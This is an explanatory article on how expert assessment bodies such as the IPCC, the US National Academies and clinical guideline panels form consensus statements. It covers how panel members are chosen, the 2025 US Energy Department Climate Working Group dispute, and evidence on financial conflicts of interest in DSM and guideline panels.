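# Expert Assessment Bodies and How They Produce Consensus Statements

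## What expert assessment bodies are and how they work

An expert assessment is a structured judgment by a group of experts on what existing research shows about a set question. The members read the published studies, rather than run new experiments, and weigh them against one another. They then write a consensus statement, a text that all or nearly all of them accept as their joint finding. Governments, medical organisations and scientific societies ask for these statements on subjects such as climate change, breast cancer screening and aviation safety. Some of the bodies that produce them are permanent, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. Others are committees that meet for a year or so, report and disband.

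Expert assessment bodies exist because a decision-maker cannot weigh the research alone. The evidence on a practical question is usually spread across hundreds or thousands of technical papers from several disciplines, and the papers often disagree. Picking a single adviser does not help much, since an official who cannot judge the research also cannot judge whether the adviser's reading of it is typical. Assessments can be very large. The IPCC's fifth assessment, finished in 2014, involved more than 830 lead authors and review editors, over 1,000 other contributors, and about 2,000 expert reviewers who sent in over 140,000 comments, according to *The IPCC* (2008, later updated), a page by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

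### Assessments, reviews, surveys and recommendations

In a single study, one team reports what it measured. An assessment panel takes that result as one piece of evidence among many.

A systematic review comes closer to an assessment. Reviewers find and select all the studies on a question by rules fixed in advance, so that another team following the same rules should end up with much the same set. They may also do a meta-analysis, which combines the results statistically into one estimate. Assessment panels often start from a systematic review and then consider questions that search rules can't settle, such as whether trials on one group of patients apply to another, or how to interpret a gap in the evidence. The US National Academies acknowledge, in booklets for new committee members included in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), that members'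 experience and reasoned judgment become crucial where data are incomplete. The Academies ask committees on risk to keep conclusions from evidence clearly separate from conclusions from judgment.

Researchers who run an opinion survey ask many experts the same questions and count the answers. The experts do not have to read anything first, meet, or defend their answers to each other, and they do not sign a joint statement. A survey can therefore show the spread of views in a field, which a joint statement may hide, but readers usually learn little from it about the reasons for those views.

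Evidence alone never settles a policy recommendation, because what somebody should do also depends on costs and values. Assessment bodies differ on whether to make such recommendations. The IPCC's rules require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", as Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. National Academies committees often do recommend. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* reported long-standing weaknesses in the systems for controlling hazards in the airspace around Reagan National Airport, where two aircraft had collided in January 2025. It also called for stronger safety management by the aviation regulator and the Army. A reader could accept the finding and still reject the remedy. The National Academies ask their reviewers to check that a report acknowledges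 when a conclusion rests mainly on value judgments or the committee's collective opinion.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

When a panel is said to have reached consensus, its members may have agreed before they met, come to agree through discussion, or accepted a text they found tolerable. The published statement may look the same in all three cases.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, an essay on committees in medical ethics, expected agreement before discussion to be uncommon. Sponsors seldom convene a committee on a question that nobody contests, and they tend to choose members who differ. The philosopher Miriam Solomon took nearly the opposite view of the conferences that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held on disputed medical questions. By her account, the researchers had usually agreed before the conference, which served to publicize their agreement. *Explicating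 different ways of consensus making*, a philosophical paper that reviews her argument, objects that she examined only two of more than 157 conferences in detail and did not show that the two were typical. It also cites breast cancer screening, on which an NIH conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions. This is weaker evidence against Solomon than it looks, because the conferences were six years apart and countries with different budgets or values can draw different advice from the same studies.

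When people hear that experts reached consensus, most probably picture them coming to agree through discussion. Benjamin thought this was most likely on questions so new that members arrive without firm positions. Even then, members may agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff of a US commission on research with human subjects, watched its eleven commissioners agree on quite detailed recommendations while the Catholics among them appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Benjamin called this "overlapping consensus", a term he took from the political philosopher John Rawls.

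The philosopher Margaret Gilbert described the remaining case, which she calls joint acceptance: the members openly agree to let a claim stand as the group's position. Andersen (2017), discussing Gilbert's work, explains that a group can commit itself to a claim that few or none of its members personally believe. This can happen through compromise, as in Benjamin's example of a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee had to advise on research with human embryos, which some people consider equal in status to adults and others do not. The majority recommended allowing research up to 14 days after fertilisation and forbidding it afterwards, so that each side got part of what it wanted. Compromise may be a fair way to settle a clash of values, but it is harder to defend on a matter of fact, because a figure halfway between two estimates may be one that nobody on the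 panel thinks correct.

Suppose fifteen specialists sign a statement that a treatment works. If they reached that view separately, their agreement is some evidence that it does, though less than fifteen independent tests would give, since they have probably read the same trials. If they reached it through discussion, their views are no longer independent, and the value of their agreement depends on how good the discussion was. The group may have found an error in the contrary studies, or one forceful member may have worn down the rest. If they merely accepted the text, the signatures show only that nobody objected strongly enough to refuse. Some signatories may think the benefit is large and others may doubt that it exists, so a reader who assumes they all believe the statement will be more confident in it than the panel was.

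Panels have motives for leaving the extent of their disagreement unclear. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), John Beatty studied how worries about credibility and authority affected a group of scientists setting the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, who had to choose between reaching consensus and accurately reporting how far they disagreed. He and Alfred Moore later proposed a stricter standard, under which members let a position stand because of the quality of the deliberation, and the group makes its minority view public. Readers could then see that the group had considered a serious alternative and that the minority felt it had a proper hearing. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* objects that this standard may be too demanding, since a minority that remains unconvinced may not be willing to give way.

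At the IPCC, "consensus" means different things for governments and scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that government representatives seek unanimity in plenary session (a meeting of all the member governments), while the scientists writing a chapter aim only to agree that they have represented each side of a scientific debate fairly. All of a chapter's authors can therefore agree on its text even when it describes an open dispute.

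### From the question to the published text

Most assessments follow the same steps. Someone sets the question and chooses the members, who gather the evidence, grade its strength and draft a text. Outsiders review the draft, someone approves it, and the body publishes it and eventually updates it.

An assessment body normally sets its question before choosing its members, because the question determines which kinds of expertise the group needs. At the National Academies, the written question is called the statement of task, and a committee must answer it without going beyond it. A committee can ask to change the statement, but according to the booklets that EPA reprinted, a group that is balanced for one purpose may not be balanced for another. At the IPCC, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the member governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget.

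Gathering evidence mostly means reading. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* gives priority to peer-reviewed papers but lets authors use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. National Academies committees also hear invited testimony in public. Grading means stating how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Many medical panels use a method called GRADE for this, and IPCC authors use calibrated language, a set of terms for uncertainty with defined meanings. In practice, drafting and grading tend to happen together, since members often find out how strong they think the evidence is only when they have to choose the wording.

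Reviewers are experts who did not write the text. The National Academies ask them whether the evidence and arguments are sound, and explicitly not whether they agree with the findings. The Academies keep the reviewers' comments confidential even after releasing the report, whereas the IPCC publishes every comment with the authors' reply. The bodies differ most in how they approve reports. The sponsor that pays for a National Academies report has no chance to suggest changes, while the IPCC member governments that request a report approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line.

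Assessment bodies differ in how they update their work. The IPCC begins a new assessment after each one ends. The National Academies do not revise past reports or remove them from their website, even if the science has changed, though they may start a new study of the same topic. An old consensus statement can therefore remain in circulation and still seem authoritative long after the evidence has changed, so its publication date matters.

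### The main bodies

The National Academies are private, non-profit institutions that work under a charter Congress granted to the National Academy of Sciences in 1863. The charter allows the Academy to honour leading scientists with membership and obliges it to advise the nation when asked. Federal agencies pay for most of the National Academies' studies. A typical study committee has about 10 to 20 unpaid members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their employers.

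The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, ran its Consensus Development Program from 1977 to 2013 to resolve disputed questions in medical practice. The panel acted as a jury of respected people who did not work closely on the topic and had no financial or career interest in it. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* calls this a court model. The program produced over 160 statements, and other countries copied its format. According to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, the agency closed the program because many other organisations had by then taken up the same work, including the National Academies and the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews.

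Clinical guideline panels write recommendations for doctors and patients on behalf of a medical society or public agency. A prominent example is the US Preventive Services Task Force, created in 1984, which advises on screening and other preventive care. Scientific societies, such as the Royal Society in London, founded in 1660, are membership organisations of researchers. Many issue short position statements on behalf of all their members, usually to tell the public or legislators the prevailing view in the field.

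The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy. Its members are governments, 195 according to the IPCC, and "the Panel" officially means those governments. The scientists who write the reports are volunteers. Governments have since commissioned international AI safety reports that borrow parts of this design.

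Guideline panels and scientific societies each follow their own organisation's rules, so their rows below describe common practice.

| Body | Who asks the question | Who writes | Who approves | How long it takes | How disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | A sponsor, often a federal agency, together with Academies staff | A volunteer committee | The committee, then the Academies after outside review | Usually six months to two years | Explanation in the text; any member may add a dissenting opinion |
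| NIH program (1977–2013) | NIH | A panel from outside the topic | The panel itself | A conference of a few days, after months of preparation | Mostly in the wording; rarely a minority statement |
| IPCC | Member governments | Volunteer authors | Member governments | About five to seven years per assessment | Chapters describe competing views; governments may put an objection on record |
| Clinical guideline panels | A medical society or health agency | Clinicians and specialists in research methods, often with patients | The parent organisation | Varies; often more than a year | Vote counts or weaker recommendations, if at all |
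| Scientific societies | The society's leaders or members | A small drafting committee | The governing council or board | Varies widely | Seldom visible |

### The IPCC's working groups and reports

The IPCC divides its subject among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people and ecosystems can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. A separate task force develops methods for counting national emissions. This division dates from 2001. The titles in the IPCC's *Timeline* (2024) show that in the 1995 assessment, Working Group II covered mitigation as well as impacts, and Working Group III covered economic and social dimensions. Titles are therefore a better guide than group numbers when comparing early volumes.

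In each assessment cycle, every working group produces a report, and a shorter synthesis report then combines their findings. The IPCC numbers its assessments, so AR6 is the Sixth Assessment Report. The first came out in 1990, the second in 1995, the third in 2001, the fourth in 2007, the fifth in 2013 and 2014, and the sixth between 2021 and 2023. Between assessments, the IPCC also publishes special reports on narrower questions, such as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested under the Paris Agreement.

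The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed the following January to publish its synthesis report in 2029. They have not agreed when the three working group reports should appear. Some want all three out before the end of the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Others want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come afterwards, arguing that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of the later dates. Governments failed to settle the matter at six sessions in a row, but the last, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, narrowed the choice to four schedules. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets these out. All four put the Working Group I report in April or May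 2028, and the last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029.

Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC's work was at risk. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget on 4 December 2026 but postponed talks on the AR7 schedule to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, accepted that the IPCC could carry on, "but under very difficult conditions".

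## How authors and panel members are chosen

The IPCC chose authors for its seventh assessment between March and August 2025. Governments and other organisations nominated candidates, and a small group of elected scientists made the final choice.

### From nomination to appointment

The IPCC's member governments agree on an outline for each report before anyone looks for authors. Until the fourth assessment, the IPCC looked for authors first. Hughes's chapter *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, which draws on interviews about how the IPCC works, explains that the order changed partly because the managers of the third assessment found they lacked the expertise for some sections.

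The IPCC asks for nominations from governments, observer organisations, and the members of its bureau, who are scientists elected by governments to lead its work. Observer organisations are bodies, including universities, that have registered with the IPCC to follow its sessions. The IPCC sent its invitations for the seventh assessment on 7 March 2025.

Each government has a "focal point", often its ministry of environment or meteorology. Researchers apply to the focal point, which decides whom to nominate. The British government's *IPCC 7th Assessment Report AR7 call for authors* (2025) gave researchers about a month to apply. Some focal points search much harder than others. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, more than 90% of focal points in developed countries had nominated someone for the fourth assessment, compared with only half of those in developing countries and "economies in transition"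 (mostly former communist states). Only 38 of 194 countries replied, and Hughes suspects the real gap is wider because governments that answer such surveys are probably more engaged.

Each working group's bureau, made up of its co-chairs and vice-chairs, picks the authors. It can also add people who were not nominated but whose publications it knows. Under procedures that the IPCC revised in 2011, the author team for a chapter or report should reflect the range of scientific views and expertise, represent the regions of the world, mix new and returning authors, and balance men and women. It should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Apart from the minimum of one, these are aims rather than quotas, but the bureau has to report to governments on how far it met them.

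An earlier version of the IPCC's rules, *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, called only for a range of views, expertise and regions. Hughes connects the concern about new authors to the release of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The emails reinforced a suspicion that a few long-standing members were keeping critical research out of the reports.

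In practice, the staff who support each working group begin by looking at citation counts and scores such as the h-index, which is 20 for a researcher with 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations. The bureau then adjusts the shortlist to fill gaps in expertise and region. For the fifth assessment, Working Group II also asked respected scientists about younger candidates whom its bureau did not know. Nominees must also pass a conflict-of-interest review.

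### What each kind of author does

The IPCC's *Tasks and Responsibilities for Lead Authors, Coordinating Lead Authors, Contributing Authors* sets out the duties of authors, review editors, expert reviewers and government focal points. Lead authors are responsible for the text of particular sections. They may write little original prose, since the job is mainly to combine what other people have published. They must also record any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus. Coordinating lead authors do the same work and are also responsible for a major part of the report, usually a chapter, and for finishing it on time.

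Contributing authors supply text, a graph or data, which the lead authors may edit or merge with other material. Lead authors can recruit them directly, so a chapter team that lacks a specialist need not wait for another round of nominations. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who do not draft it but check that the authors properly consider reviewers' comments and that real controversies appear in the text.

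### Who was chosen for the seventh assessment

On 18 August 2025, the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors. That was about 18% of nominees, compared with about 25% for the sixth assessment. The nomination count for the sixth assessment comes from Hughes, and the other figures come from the IPCC.

| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
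|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | More than 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

The global south's share of authors depends on whether one counts by citizenship or workplace. In an analysis for Carbon Brief, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, Tandon (2025) found that half of the authors are citizens of countries in the global south but only 42% work there. That 42% is still a record for an assessment. The authors work in 90 countries. Britain has the most, with 59, but 28 of those are citizens of other countries. The United States has 55, followed by Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

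Citizenship partly indicates what a team knows, because an author who has moved from Nairobi to London may still know East African conditions and research well. Workplace is a better guide to who has the library access, research funding and free time that unpaid authorship requires. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief that researchers from the global south often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north.

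### How US researchers were nominated

For earlier assessments, the US government collected names and sent them to the IPCC. The government stopped in February 2025, when it also skipped the meeting in China where the outlines were agreed. NASA, the US space agency, kept one of its participants from attending and ended funding for a unit that supported the authors, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025).

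Ten American universities and research institutions were already IPCC observers, so they could nominate experts themselves. In March they formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. The alliance opened a website where researchers could put themselves forward, and in April its members submitted just over 280 nominations, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. When the US government announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC, the alliance stated that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would continue in their roles. It has also raised money for their travel.

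The US total still fell from 74 authors in the sixth assessment to 55, by Carbon Brief's count. The number from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for weather and oceans, fell from eight to one, who was due to retire in April 2025. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who chairs the alliance, said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* that she was not worried about the lower number, "because it's made space for other folks". She was concerned about whether the chosen authors would get support and be free of federal interference. The observer route can therefore replace a government's nominations, at least in a country with well-funded universities that have already registered, but it helps much less in a country without them.

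### Which institutions supply the authors

IPCC authorship has become far less concentrated. In 1990, 35 authors from 12 countries compiled the Working Group I report, and Brazil, China and India were the only developing countries represented, with one lead author each. Women made up 8% of authors in the first assessment. In the sixth assessment, 53% of authors were new to the IPCC.

Some institutions nevertheless appear repeatedly. Of the 63 British authors in the fifth assessment, 32 came from five institutions: the Met Office Hadley Centre and the universities of Exeter, Oxford, Cambridge and East Anglia. Hughes, citing a study by Corbera and colleagues of authorship in Working Group III, reports that such traditional centres remain better represented.

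She argues that the measures of merit help to produce this pattern. Publication counts favour people who write in English for journals that American and British academics edit. A 2003 study she cites found that English-speaking countries published 66% of the science journals and 85% of the social science journals in a leading index. A bureau could apply its criteria honestly and still choose people from much the same universities each time. Some authors also told Hughes that only half of a team contributes meaningfully, and hinted at which half. She reads this as a prejudice that follows nationality, race and gender. If she is right, counting the names on a chapter overstates how widely the IPCC shares the writing.

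None of this shows that different authors would have reached different conclusions about the climate. But regional balance is also meant to build trust. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, observed that many developing countries did not trust assessments that their own scientists had no part in.

### Specialists and outsiders

The effect of composition on results is easier to see in medicine, where researchers have given panels of different specialists the same evidence. In a common design, the panellists read a summary of the research and rate how appropriate a procedure would be for each of a long list of imaginary patients. Hutchings and Raine reviewed such studies in 2006. Doctors who perform a procedure usually judge it appropriate for more patients than other doctors do.

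Since everyone read the same summary, the difference in ratings must come from the panellists themselves, and could reflect self-interest or knowledge. A surgeon may overrate an operation because she has built a career on it, or rate it correctly because she has seen how patients recover. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, but they suggest that whoever chooses the mix of specialties on a panel can shift its advice even when the evidence stays the same.

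The IPCC relies on specialists and selects them partly for their publications, so many of its authors assess research that includes their own papers. Specialists know which results other teams have failed to repeat and which methods have hidden flaws, and much of this is never published. But they are poorly placed to notice an assumption that their whole field shares. The juries of outsiders at the NIH's consensus conferences had no work of their own to defend, but outsiders depend on specialists to explain the evidence and may not notice what the specialists leave out.

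A mixed panel seems better for most questions, with enough specialists to catch technical mistakes and enough outsiders to make the specialists explain their reasoning. The IPCC brings in some outside perspective through its new authors and review editors, although both usually come from the same broad field.

### The Climate Working Group

In spring 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, invited John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States. He did not call for nominations, and the public did not know the group existed. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. noted in *A Red Team Climate Report* (2025) that all five had long argued that official climate assessments overlooked important issues. The Energy Department published their report on 29 July. According to the department's *Climate* page, they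 concluded that warming appears less economically damaging than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

Wright said in his foreword that he had chosen the five for their "rigor, honesty, and willingness to elevate the debate" and had not controlled their conclusions. Curry (2025) defended the report on her blog as a corrective to the IPCC and the US National Climate Assessment, which in her view had neglected natural variability and the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants. All five approved the text line by line, but she said it was not a "consensus seeking" document. She acknowledged that the deadline was short and that the members' expertise had helped determine which topics they covered. Eight Energy Department scientists and administrators reviewed the draft. Pielke called it a "red team" report, meaning one intended to challenge the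 accepted view and provoke debate.

More than 85 scientists replied with a 459-page document that called the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. The critics were volunteers, so they were not a balanced panel either. They outnumbered the report's five authors, but that is little evidence that they were right, so a reader has to judge the particular errors they listed.

Emails that came out later raised a separate problem with the report's purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to repeal its "endangerment finding", the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which is the basis for much US climate regulation. In April 2025 an Energy Department official told the five that their charge was to update "the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". That email appears in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules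 Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that sued. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, quotes another email, in which McKitrick imagined National Academies reviewers granting the report some valid points but calling it biased.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires government advisory groups to have fairly balanced membership, open meetings and public records. Wright disbanded the group three weeks later. The government argued that the law did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts and information with an official. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September, and the Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the government had broken the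 law. Records released on the judge's orders indicated that the group had held at least 18 closed meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

On 30 January 2026, Young declared that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the violations were established. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that the government had repaired the harm by releasing the records. He dismissed the EPA from the case and refused to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online. The ruling concerned how the Department had set up and run the group, not whether its science was right.

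A National Academies committee had meanwhile reviewed the same question and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Comparing the two reports does not isolate the effect of membership, because the groups also differed in their instructions, deadlines and outside review. But Wright had picked five people whose views were already well known, so their agreement added almost nothing to their arguments. The EPA cited the report by Wright's group 22 times in its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. In the final rule of February 2026, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency said it was not relying on the group or its report and based the repeal on its reading of the law.

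## Financial ties and other conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a drug have often worked with the company that makes it. They may have run the drug's trials, advised the company or given paid talks about the drug to other doctors. *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors* quotes the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), which defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment. Because the definition concerns risk, a panel member can have a conflict without having behaved badly or reached a biased conclusion.

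### Types of conflict

A panel member has a financial conflict if she could gain or lose money from what the panel concludes. The usual sources are salaries, shares, patents, consulting fees, paid lectures and research grants. An intellectual conflict involves reputation or career, as when a psychologist helps to assess a therapy that she invented. Organisations can have institutional conflicts. For example, a medical society that publishes a guideline may depend on donations from drug companies, and it would still depend on them if it replaced the panel's members.

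Intellectual conflicts are hard to separate from ordinary opinions. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) mostly reserved the term "conflict of interest" for money. It treated a firm public position as a possible "bias", which the Academies could offset by appointing someone with an opposing view. Members could assess a body of research that included their own papers, but they could not join a committee whose central purpose was to evaluate their own work.

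### Disclosure, recusal, caps and exclusion

Panels that require disclosure ask members to state their ties and leave readers to judge them. This allows outside scrutiny, but the ties remain, and disclosure depends on members being candid. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* identified conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors across 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies. Only one guideline contained a disclosure statement, and it covered three people. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, drew on social science research to raise the concern that disclosure may worsen bias. One possible reason is that advisers who have declared an interest feel freer to push their views, while their listeners don't discount those views enough.

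A recused member leaves the discussion or abstains from the vote when the panel reaches a question that affects her interests. This works well enough for a member who owns shares in one of a dozen companies in the field. A member with ties to most of those companies would have to miss most of the meeting, and she could still influence related questions that she is allowed to discuss.

A cap limits the share of members with conflicts so that they can't outvote the rest, but a persuasive minority or a chair with conflicts can still steer the discussion. Organisations also break their own caps. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 41 organisations reported requiring that most panel members be free of conflicts, but 25 of them had issued a guideline for which most panel members disclosed industry ties.

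An exclusion rule keeps people off a panel only if it covers their conflicts. A rule about current payments would not exclude a consultant whose contract ended last month and who hopes for another. Rules about money also do not cover intellectual conflicts.

The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for guideline panels are the usual benchmark in medicine. As Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) summarise them in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, panel members should have no conflicts whenever possible, members with conflicts should be a minority, and the chair should have none.

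### Psychiatry's diagnostic manual

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which sets the criteria for psychiatric diagnoses in the United States and influences them elsewhere. Broadening the definition of a disorder can create more customers for drugs that treat it, even though the DSM's panels do not recommend drugs. The fourth edition, DSM-IV, disclosed nothing about its panel members' finances. After criticism, the association required panel members for the fifth edition to disclose theirs.

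Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012), in *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, found that the policy had not reduced the ties. On the task force that oversaw the manual, the share of members with industry ties rose from 57% for DSM-IV to 69% for DSM-5. Most members also had ties on about three-quarters of the 13 smaller panels that revised particular groups of disorders. The proportion of members with ties was 67% for mood disorders, 83% for psychotic disorders and 100% for sleep disorders, all areas where drugs are the first treatment.

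The policy also had gaps. Members could receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. They did not have to state amounts, report unrestricted research grants, or say whether their fees came from a speakers' bureau, in which a company hires doctors to give talks about its products. No panel member listed a speakers' bureau, but Cosgrove and Krimsky searched the internet and found that 15% had disclosed elsewhere that they served on a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

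The association did not post members' disclosures for DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis and colleagues, 2024) therefore used Open Payments, a federal database of companies' reported payments to American doctors. According to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*, 92 of the 168 contributors were US-based physicians. Companies paid 55 of them a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019, about 71% of it for research. The 12 people who worked on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million of this, and one of them received $2.7 million.

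The 60% figure for DSM-5-TR and the 69% figure for the DSM-5 task force can't be compared to show a trend, because the older study used members' own statements and the newer one used company reports that covered only American doctors. The 60% also includes people who received tens of dollars. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who studies such payments, told The Transmitter that he suspected many had accepted only a free meal, and that a fuller breakdown would have separated them from the few who received large sums.

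The association replied that decision-makers could not receive more than $5,000 from industry, that an independent committee had reviewed other contributors' disclosures, and that the revision contained nothing about specific treatments. William Narrow, a former research director of DSM-5, said he saw no decisions made to benefit industry. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study, did not allege deliberate wrongdoing, but answered that outsiders could not check this because the association had not published transcripts or its reasoning.

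Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, thinks the argument about money leaves out a larger problem. In MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding*, he said that people with an intense interest in a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. If he is right, a panel of unpaid experts with such an interest could widen a definition as readily as a panel of paid industry consultants.

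### Panels that widened disease definitions

Moynihan and colleagues looked for the same pattern across medicine by examining the most recent panel publications on how to define or diagnose 14 common conditions in the United States. Of the 16 publications, ten proposed changes that would widen the definition, one proposed narrowing it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None rigorously assessed how a wider definition might harm people newly classified as ill.

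Fourteen of the panels had disclosure sections. On average, 75% of their members had industry ties, and the members with ties had them to a median of seven companies. Twelve of the panels had chairs with ties. The panel that created "pre-hypertension", a category for people whose blood pressure doctors had previously considered normal, had 11 members. Eight of them had ties to Bristol-Myers Squibb, eight to Merck and eight to Novartis, all of which sold drugs for high blood pressure. The average share of members with ties was 76% on panels that published in 2012 and 74% on earlier ones, so the Institute of Medicine's standards had made little visible difference by then.

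Moynihan and colleagues warn against concluding that the money led panels to widen their definitions. They had no comparison group of panels without ties, and the one panel in their sample that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 88% of its members. Panels may also widen a definition because new research shows that milder cases are dangerous. The study is good evidence that ties were common and that panels neglected harms, but it provides almost no evidence that the ties caused the neglect.

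### Whether ties change conclusions

To test whether financial ties affect recommendations, researchers have to compare documents whose authors had ties with documents whose authors did not. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, collected 21 studies that made this comparison. For each type of document, they calculated a relative risk, which is how often documents with financial conflicts favoured a drug or device, divided by how often documents without them did. A value of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

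| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | Yes, narrowly |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | Yes |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | Yes |

Guidelines with conflicts made favourable recommendations an estimated 26% more often than those without. A doctor who read about nine guidelines with conflicts would find one more favourable recommendation than in the same number without. Narrative reviews are literature reviews without a systematic search, and opinion pieces include editorials and letters. The estimate is largest for opinion pieces, perhaps because their authors have the most freedom to interpret the evidence, but its interval is also by far the widest.

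All four intervals include 1, so no single result rules out chance. But all four results point in the same direction, and when Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the four types, they got an estimate of 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44, which excludes 1. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it calls for some caution. A separate analysis of 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees found that members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21), a smaller but more precise estimate.

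Confounding is a more serious problem than chance. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents differed in ways other than their authors' finances. Some studies compared reports on different cancer drugs, for example, and companies may spend more on experts in fields where the drugs work well. A company may also hire people who already liked its product before it paid them. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

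A modest bias in favour of the product still seems more likely than none. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite other reviews that found the same direction of effect in industry-funded trials and in systematic reviews that had industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest. They found only one study of intellectual and professional interests, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often as panels without one, but the confidence interval for that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so their interest is partly financial.

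### Disputes at the National Academies

Since 1997, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required the National Academies to make their best efforts to keep people with relevant conflicts off committees that advise federal agencies. The Academies may make an exception if they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it. Critics and the Academies have disagreed ever since about what counts as a conflict.

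In *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin 2006), the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a health advocacy group, examined 21 National Academies committees with a total of 320 members. CSPI reported that at least 56 members (18%) had financial ties within the previous five years to a company or industry relevant to their committee's topic. It also counted 66 members with pro-industry positions and only nine who worked for, or were closely identified with, environmental or public interest groups. CSPI did not assess whether any of the committees' reports was wrong. Its five-year window was much stricter than the Academies' rule, which covered only current interests.

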